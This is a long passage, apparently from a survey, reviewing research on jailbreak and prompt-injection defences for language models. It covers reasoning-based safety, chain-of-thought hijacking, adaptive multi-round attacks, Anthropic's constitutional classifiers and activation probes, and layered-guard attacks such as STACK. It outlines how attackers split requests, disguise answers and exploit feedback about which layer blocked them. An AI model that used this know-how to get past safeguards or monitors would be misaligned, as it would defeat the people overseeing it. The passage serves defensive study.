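Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the trained model never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This is a better result than Intention Analysis's, because much of that defence's safety came from extra refusals.

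Reasoning should help, because it gives the model time to work out requests that it would miss if it gave a quick verdict. In an example from OpenAI, o1 decoded a disguised request in its reasoning, recognised that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

Longer reasoning also seemed to protect models better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that when o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, many attacks succeeded less often, in many cases almost never, though it also reports important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust.

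*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance because their training included attacked data. Similarly, SAGE worked well only on models that readily acted on their own verdicts.

### Whether the reasoning decides anything

A chain of thought that discusses safety rules looks like a second check on the request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested how much this reasoning affects the decision to answer or refuse in four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. The tests used harmful prompts from difficult benchmarks and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

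A probe trained on each model's hidden-state activations at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (chance is 50%). A similar classifier given only that token did little better than chance. Much of the decision is therefore already present in the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning.

They then cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each point. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, the quantity

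$$4q(1-q)$$

is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the models averaged below 0.2, which is what a 95-to-5 split on every prompt would give. This shows that answers from the same starting point agree with each other, though an answer given after the full reasoning might still differ.

Turning the reasoning on and off is a more direct test. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same majority decision either way. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three models complied more overall, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more.

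Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly completes a decision the model has already begun to make. If so, the reasoning is a poor independent check on that decision. But an early decision can be correct, and many requests don't need much thought. The finding may also apply less to heavily disguised requests, which a model can't judge until it has decoded them.

### Attacks on the reasoning

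Attacks aimed at a model's safety reasoning can remove the protection it provides. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) made open-weight models, including the gpt-oss series, skip their safety reasoning or follow the attacker's reasoning instead. The attacks had success rates of up to 90%, and most did not require access to the weights. The researchers call such safeguards necessary but not sufficient.

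Ordinary queries can be enough to attack a closed model. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used them in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* to get harmful answers to 94% to 100% of 100 requests from Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three earlier attacks on reasoning had succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet on only 5% to 22% of the same requests, so its resistance to published attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance to a new one. In Qwen3-14B, an open model, they also found that an activation pattern linked to refusal weakened as the reasoning grew longer.

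More reasoning effort did not stop the attack. On 50 requests to GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high, differences of only a few requests.

Reasoning can make a model harder to fool with old methods while giving attackers a new target, which may help explain why the results seem to conflict. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies in which reasoning reduces safety often use attacks built for reasoning models, while those in which it helps use general attacks. It cites one attack that cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. It also cites a test in which general attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 39.1% of the time against its non-reasoning counterpart.

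Developers can also train models to resist these attacks. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a way to teach a model to notice when its reasoning has gone wrong and correct it. In the paper's own tests, an attack that tampered with the reasoning succeeded significantly less often against a model trained this way than against other models. Given what happened to the defences trained on known attacks, an outside team would need to try a new attack to show how much of this gain lasts.

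### One attempt or fifteen

These attackers all learned from earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much that matters for newer models. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does an office task, such as reviewing expenses, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. The attacker, also a language model, gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 contests in all.

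| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract by Jain and colleagues in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes. A broader scoring rule, which counts protected information anywhere in the reply, raises the total from 108 successes to 152.

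Retrying alone doesn't explain the increase. Across all three defenders, 0.32% of attacks worked in the first round. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed 4.7% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.4%. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 attempts but no history won none, though the sample is small enough that their true success rate could be as high as about 10%. In the tests on SAGE, by contrast, repeating exactly the same text was enough.

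Attacks also succeeded less often when the defender had a memory of earlier rounds. When the attacker's instructions assumed a fresh session each time, the success rate was 57% against defenders without memory and 31% against defenders with it. When the instructions took that memory into account, the rate was 15%. A check that evaluates each attempt in isolation can't detect repeated attempts, which are an obvious sign of an attack.

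Jain and colleagues also told the defenders to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. This helped even though the attacker could adapt to the instruction. Over six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none, but the instruction had no effect in one where the attacker was trying to obtain a secret. Added instructions did worse in Nasr and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the attacker had 800 queries there and only 15 rounds here.

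The team also replayed 62 successful attack sequences. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. Transfer between models depended heavily on direction, as it did with the image detectors of 2017. Sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time.

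### How much effort attackers spend

One objection to all these tests is that they assume more effort than most attackers will make. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, and that they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Many people who want a harmful answer paste in a prompt they found online and give up if it fails. The static results are the relevant ones for these attackers, and a filter like PIGuard stops them.

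The tests gave the attacker other advantages. A user of a commercial system rarely sees a filter's confidence score, and someone who plants text in a web page may never learn what an agent did with it. The tests also didn't simulate a provider closing an account after noticing dozens of blocked attempts. Because attackers without feedback did badly in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, withholding feedback could protect a system more than adding another filter.

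However, these attacks took little effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 21 to 46 with a filter, or about 1.6 to 3.5 times as many. These medians exclude the scenarios that the search never broke, which makes PIGuard look easier to beat than it was. The contests in Jain and colleagues' benchmark took under seven minutes on average, and the attackers were commercially available models.

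Attackers can also save each other effort by sharing a text that works, at least until the provider blocks it. An open-weight model has no provider to block the text, and attackers can practise on a private copy with full feedback. Expense is a stronger deterrent for the best-protected commercial systems, such as the two for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated 14,000 dollars. That price would deter most people, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

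## Separate classifiers placed around the model

The filters that Nasr and colleagues broke were small or general-purpose products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built larger classifiers that look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They run separately from the target model's answer, and attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Some are not entirely separate, because they are related to the model they protect.

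### What each classifier can see

An input classifier reads only the request, so an attacker can try splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless and scattering them through a longer text. An attacker can try to get past an output classifier, which reads only the answer, by asking the model to disguise the answer. The disguised answer may mean nothing to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

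An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes both tricks harder. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) left exchange classifiers out of the system they tested in *STACK*, a study of layered safeguards, because text that gets past the input classifier might also get past an exchange classifier.

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A classifier that reads answers then has to judge unfinished text, and it can't take back words the user has already seen.

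### Training classifiers from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first design, which pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. The training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Some rules name content to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and others name content to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The training then has four steps:

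1. A model with no refusal training writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. The team adds a large pool of harmless text and fine-tunes language models on the whole collection.

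To cover a new kind of harm, the developer rewrites the rules and repeats the process.

The output classifier gives a score after every token, which estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as any score passes a threshold, so the highest score so far is what counts:

$$p(t_{1:T'}) = \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z(t_{1:\tau}))$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the answer up to token $T'$, $z$ is the classifier's raw score, and $\sigma$ turns that score into a probability. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. The team therefore began by training on each token's score separately and gradually moved to the maximum.

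### Two systems behind one set of headlines

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. About 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model with no refusal training would give. The team estimates that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

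None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered, and nine got more than six. No report got more than five answered in full detail. The participants knew how the system was built, and most could retry once after learning which of their answers had counted, which is more feedback than a real attacker would have. In many of the best reports, participants took advantage of the scoring, for example by getting very long answers that touched on enough of the expected points. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a software bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

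Anthropic fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. A classifier can therefore share its starting weights with the model it protects and still resist thousands of hours of attack. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which limits what the result shows, since a system that strict would stop many attacks whatever model it came from.

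Sharma and colleagues then built a version that people could use. The table shows how different the two systems were.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers fine-tuned from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Target model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Subject | All four weapon types | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People, about 4,700 hours | Prepared prompts |
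| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra compute | – | 23.7% |

The paper's abstract reports both the thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38-point refusal figure, but the system with that low refusal figure was not the one attacked for thousands of hours.

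The team also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier with only instructions and examples, which is close to a self-check in a separate call. Training for the task mattered more than model size. The smaller, trained Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three prompted Sonnet versions, refused fewer ordinary requests and used less compute.

Another comparison used a sample of prompts from the human attacks. They succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's own refusals alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the prompts that got past Claude and the input classifier. Without a figure for the output classifier alone, we can't tell whether the two classifiers fail independently.

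Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. That figure holds only if the steps are independent. They would not be for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, who would get nearly every answer.

### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the first design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that attackers could beat it by splitting up their requests and disguising the model's answers. The disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but under two attacks of this kind it scored 32.3% and 49%. The team worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that someone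 could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

A single exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It had no special training for this role because the ordinary input classifier already worked well when it also read the model's answer. It used 50% more compute than the old pair because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

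The next design, called a cascade, saves compute by putting a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one, which is fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger one.

A cascade is easy to confuse with the stacks in the earlier arithmetic, but it works the other way round. In a stack, an attack has to get past every layer. In a cascade, an attack that gets past the front stage never meets the next one. If the front stage misses a share $p_1$ of attacks and the next stage misses a share $p_2$ of those it receives, the cascade misses

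$$p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2$$

With miss rates of 1% and 10%, the cascade misses 10.9% of harmful inputs, while two independent layers with those rates would miss 0.1%. The cascade reduces the compute needed for checking, but its first stage has to catch nearly every harmful input.

### A probe on the target's own activations

In the final design, the front stage is a hidden-state probe on the target model itself. At each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the target, written as one long list $\psi_t$, and computes

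$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Training only has to find the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The target already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't set off an alarm, and they gave each position in the text a weight

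$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions that look harmless to the probe get little weight, so it can rate the beginning as safe and wait. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

The probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. It did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier and better than the smaller one, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone and better than combining the two text classifiers.

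Cunningham and colleagues say this is because the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe added the most even though it is the check most closely tied to the target. But the comparison is between checks, and the two text classifiers share a developer, training examples and the text they read. The team didn't measure whether the probe tends to miss the same attacks that fool the target.

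There is good reason to hope that a probe won't fail whenever its target model does. Like other small classifiers that only give a score, a probe can't be persuaded to let a request through. To get past it, an attacker would need wording that the target interprets as a harmful request but that produces harmless-looking activations. The probe shares the target's weights, as the self-checks discussed earlier do, but not its vulnerability to persuasion.

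The probe could still be beaten. The attacks in the 7,000 exchanges were not adapted to it, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Luke Bailey and others in which attackers got past similar monitors by disguising the activations those monitors read.

### What attackers found in each design

In the final system, the probe scores every answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to make the decision, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The table compares the four designs. An attack is serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the usual detail.

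| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

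The final design uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the team recorded the system's decisions without acting on them, and it would have refused one request in 2,000.

The gains in security are less certain because they rest on so few successful attacks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the exchange classifier is stronger than the first design is weaker still, because two equally strong systems would give a difference at least that favourable to it about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also protected different Claude models in the tests, and the team changed the questions and the prizes partway through.

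Four attacks on the first design got the model to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours' work each. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. No attack on the final design did so in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, and the only serious one took 30 hours.

No participant in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Prizes attract only some kinds of attackers, and the programme's results alone made the cascade look stronger than it was.

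### A pipeline attacked one part at a time

All of these results come from the company that built the classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a similar system from public models so they could attack it freely. It placed an input classifier before Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and an output classifier after it. Their study appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026.

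The first experiment tested six guards against three existing attacks. PAP rewords a request persuasively, ReNeLLM rewrites it and sets it inside another task, and Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. None of these attacks was designed for this kind of system. The table gives the percentage of requests each attack broke on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests about weapons, within 40 tries for PAP, 200 for ReNeLLM and 1,000 for Best-of-N. An answer counted only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave it the highest possible score.

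| Guard | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 42 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84 | 28 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 64 | 100 | 4 |

The best guard was Gemma 2, an ordinary Google chat model given an instruction and a few examples. ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from the same model as a guard, did worse. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because Anthropic trained its classifiers on exactly the harm they had to detect, while ShieldGemma covers harmful content in general.

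The Qwen3 guard, a smaller relative of the target, let through slightly more attacks than Gemma 2. The gap was wider on StrongREJECT, a broader set of requests, where the PAP attack succeeded 33% of the time with the Qwen guard and 12% with Gemma. This would be expected if related models share weaknesses. But the Qwen guard still beat Llama Guard and WildGuard on most of these tests, so a guard's quality matters at least as much as its family.

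The team then wrote an attack for this kind of system. It targeted the model and the two Gemma classifiers one at a time, then combined what worked on each. The attacker couldn't see any weights or scores but could tell which part had blocked a request. The attack succeeded on 71% of requests, while the older attacks had succeeded on none.

In a harder test, the attacker prepared on a stand-in system with simpler classifiers based on Qwen3, then used the results against the Gemma classifiers. This broke 33%, so an attack can sometimes transfer between guards from different families. However, the team helped the attacker by trying texts on the individual Gemma classifiers and picking the most promising ones. The authors expect this version to fail against a classifier that reads answers as they appear.

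McKenzie and colleagues made the defence's task easier by letting each system refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could. Models often refuse some of those requests by mistake, so the 15% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Other features of the test put the defence at a disadvantage. The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and McKenzie and colleagues say in a summary for general readers, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), that their models were probably much smaller than those in commercial use and lacked the extensive training data behind Anthropic's classifiers.

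The layers gave partial protection. PAP broke 99% of requests with no guard, while the better attack broke 71% with the layers in place. Part of the drop came from the attack itself, because the text added to get past the classifiers also distracted the target model and made its answers less useful. The computing time to prepare the attacks cost about $1,000 for the 71% version and $30 for the other, excluding earlier experiments.

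The team also used this general approach of attacking each safeguard separately on commercial systems, and got harmful answers about biological weapons from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. On Opus 4, one method succeeded on 79% of 100 questions. Anthropic and OpenAI then fixed some of the weaknesses. The team had Anthropic's permission, and they expect that Anthropic would otherwise have banned their account for sending so many harmful requests.

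### Why it helps to know which layer said no

The gap between 71% and 33% has several causes, but feedback is probably an important one. Suppose an attacker faces two layers, and one wording in a hundred gets past each. If the system reveals which layer blocked a request, the attacker can work on one layer at a time, which takes about 100 tries per layer, or 200 in total. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker has to get past both layers at once, which happens once in 10,000 tries.

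| Layers | Tries needed if told which layer blocked | Tries needed if not told |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,000,000 |

Each new layer multiplies the attacker's work if refusals don't reveal which layer blocked the attempt, but only adds to it if they do. The example assumes that getting past one layer doesn't help the attacker get past the other. If the same wording always got past both, 100 tries would be enough in either case, and hiding the source of a refusal would make no difference.

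Real systems often give this information away. McKenzie and colleagues found that the programming interface for Claude Opus 4 stated which part had blocked a request. GPT-5 didn't state it, but an attacker could work it out from when the block came. They make several recommendations to developers:

- Make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the target model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
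- Send a request through every stage even after one has flagged it, so that response times reveal nothing. This should cost little, because few ordinary requests get flagged.
- Keep the safeguard models private, along with any close relatives, and don't offer them as a separate moderation service.
- Make the safeguards different from any model an attacker could practise on, by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model.
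- Test the whole system with attacks designed to get past several layers.

Keeping safeguards private matters because an attacker with a good substitute for them can get detailed feedback without sending anything to the real system. The attack that succeeded 33% of the time needed only 40 tries per request against the real system, so a provider watching for repeated attempts would have had fewer to detect.

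### Reminders, guards and hidden states side by side

Few studies have compared different kinds of check on the same tests. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, using 13 attacks on two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how much each defence reduced the attack success rate, so 100% means that no attacks succeeded with the defence in place. The table shows their results averaged over the 13 attacks, along with the drawbacks they measured.

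| | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction on Mistral-7B | 31% | 69% | 88% |
| Reduction on Llama-3-8B | 91% | 58% | 92% |
| Extra tokens | 87 | 636 | 298 |
| Extra memory | None | 15.3 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Extra time | 1.4 s | 0.8 s | 3.2 s |

Self-Reminder is the closest of the three to a self-check, although the model does not give a verdict. It added almost no overhead and worked extremely well on Llama, but poorly on Mistral. Its effectiveness, like SAGE's, depended on how readily the target model refuses. The self-evaluation check that Mia and colleagues tested, in which the model does give a verdict, roughly halved the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B.

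Hidden State Guard had the best averages. It stopped almost everything except two attacks, one that spreads a request over a conversation and one that uses other languages, where the reduction was between 20% and 49%. Xu and colleagues list it as needing an extra model but no access to the target's weights, so it apparently reads the hidden states of a helper model and seems to work differently from Anthropic's probe. They also say defences of this type still need testing against attackers who know about them.

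Llama Guard protected Llama, which comes from the same developer, somewhat less well than it protected Mistral. This is weak evidence that Llama Guard and Llama share weaknesses, because the results vary so much between attacks that an 11-point difference in the averages means little. Attacks that get past Llama's stronger refusals may also be harder to detect.

A separate guard can stop fewer attacks than a self-reminder. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack that unfolds over several turns. On average, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with no defence, 87% with Llama Guard 4 and 80% with a self-reminder.

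### Guards with the same base model as their target

It is often hard to find out whether a deployed guard shares a base model with its target. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, tend to describe what the safeguards do rather than what the developer built them from. For example, according to documents that McKenzie and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 had classifiers on its inputs and outputs, while GPT-5 had classifiers on its inputs and a slower check on whole conversations, which could lead to stricter filtering or a ban. OpenAI has also described a cascade whose first stage decides only whether a conversation is about biology.

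Anthropic's research papers describe a prototype whose guards shared a base model with the target. Anthropic then built guards from the smaller Haiku models, which had different weights from the target but the same developer and probably much of the same training data. The final design again uses the target's own weights, through the probe.

With open models, the relationship between the guard and the model it protects is public. OpenAI fine-tuned its guard model gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, its open-weight chat model. A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard to screen requests to gpt-oss therefore has two models with a common origin, much like Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3. Fine-tuning may have changed the guard enough that it fails on different requests, but these studies don't show whether it did. Attackers can also test attacks on both models in private and see which one blocked each attempt.

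## Checkers from a different model family

A developer can avoid using a guard related to the model it protects, as Llama Guard 2 is to Llama 3, by choosing one from another company. The two models could still share weaknesses, because their training data and the requests they learned to refuse overlap. Most of the evidence about shared weaknesses comes from models that answer users or take tests, and only a little comes from guards.

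### Similar representations and transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines why some jailbreaks transfer from one model to another and others don't. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it helped with the harmful request. A prompt's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher.

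The team measured similarity between models with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. They recorded each model's activations at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers. Then, for every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest. If $G$ is the set of all pairs of a prompt and a listed neighbour for one model, and $G'$ is the same set for another model, their similarity is

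$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

The similarity score works for models of different sizes because it compares only which prompts each model groups together. A score of 0.28 means the two models' lists share about 44 of their 100 entries on average. Few pairs scored above 0.5, or about 67 shared entries.

For each pair of models, the team then measured how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against the other. They calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger against the first than a prompt that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did this in both directions and averaged the results.

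Strength predicted transfer well for every pair of very similar models, but only for some of the less similar pairs. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues show these results in charts and give no correlation coefficient. They also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the link look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

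High similarity is therefore a warning sign when choosing a checker, but low similarity doesn't guarantee a good choice. The measure also doesn't show how many attacks get through. A model beaten by only the strongest 1% of prompts would still score very high if those prompts were also the strongest against the other model. Chang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks are strong against every model, which alone would raise the scores of all pairs.

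### Making two models more alike

Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar safety training. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues changed how similar models were through distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They used three teacher-student pairs from different families. Each student was trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

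Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B. The student's lists of neighbours now shared about 59 of 100 entries with the teacher's, up from 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. After training, jailbreaks that were strong against the student succeeded more often against the teacher in all three pairs, both for existing prompts and for new attacks tuned to the student's weights.

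This is better evidence than the correlation, but the training also changed which prompts counted as strong. If the added refusals made a student harder to break, only the more powerful jailbreaks would still have counted, and those tend to work on any model. Training the same student on a third model's answers would show how much of the gain came from the student resembling its teacher.

The experiment also shows how an attacker could reduce the benefit of an unfamiliar model. The attacker can ask a closed model ordinary questions, which are unlikely to alert its provider, and use the answers to make an open model a better practice target. This is harder with a guard that returns only a verdict, and harder still if the attacker can't query the guard separately. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers based on their results, but all 20 models they tested were answering models,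 so they did not test whether jailbreaks transfer less readily to classifiers.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary tasks

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They then estimated how this agreement depends on what the models have in common.

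| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing an architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Effect of both being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation better. On HELM, this difference in accuracy affects agreement about six times as much as sharing a company does. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both a company and an architecture has a larger effect than the accuracy difference. On both, models from different companies agree far more often than they would by chance.

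These percentages do not translate into joint miss rates for safety checks. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a check on a harmful request has only one, which is to pass it, so two checkers that both miss an attack always agree. The relevant figure is how often both miss the same attack, which Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others.

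Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also counts how often models are wrong on the same questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected for independent models with the same accuracy. Zero therefore means the two models agree no more often than independent models would. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

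If that trend has continued, today's much stronger models share even more of their mistakes. But both studies date from the first half of 2025, and a trend in exam mistakes may not hold for safety checks.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' answers to exam questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After the team controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. A checker that reads finished answers might also be lenient towards a target that resembles it, but the team did not ask these judges about harm.

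Work on panels of judges reports the phi coefficient, which can be used directly in the arithmetic for two layers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average phi between two judges' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Items on which people disagreed accounted for little of this overlap, but an item can confuse models without confusing people.

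*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to check product labels for online shops. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 when they came from the same model family and 0.34 when they came from different families. Some of the same-family pairs appear to be one model with two prompts, which would make the gap larger than if those pairs were different models from one developer.

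Suppose two safety checks each miss 10% of attacks and have the same correlations. Together they would miss 5.8% of attacks if they came from the same model family, 4.1% if they came from different families, and 1% if their misses were independent. Using a second family would therefore stop nearly a third of the attacks that get past a same-family pair, but most would still get through.

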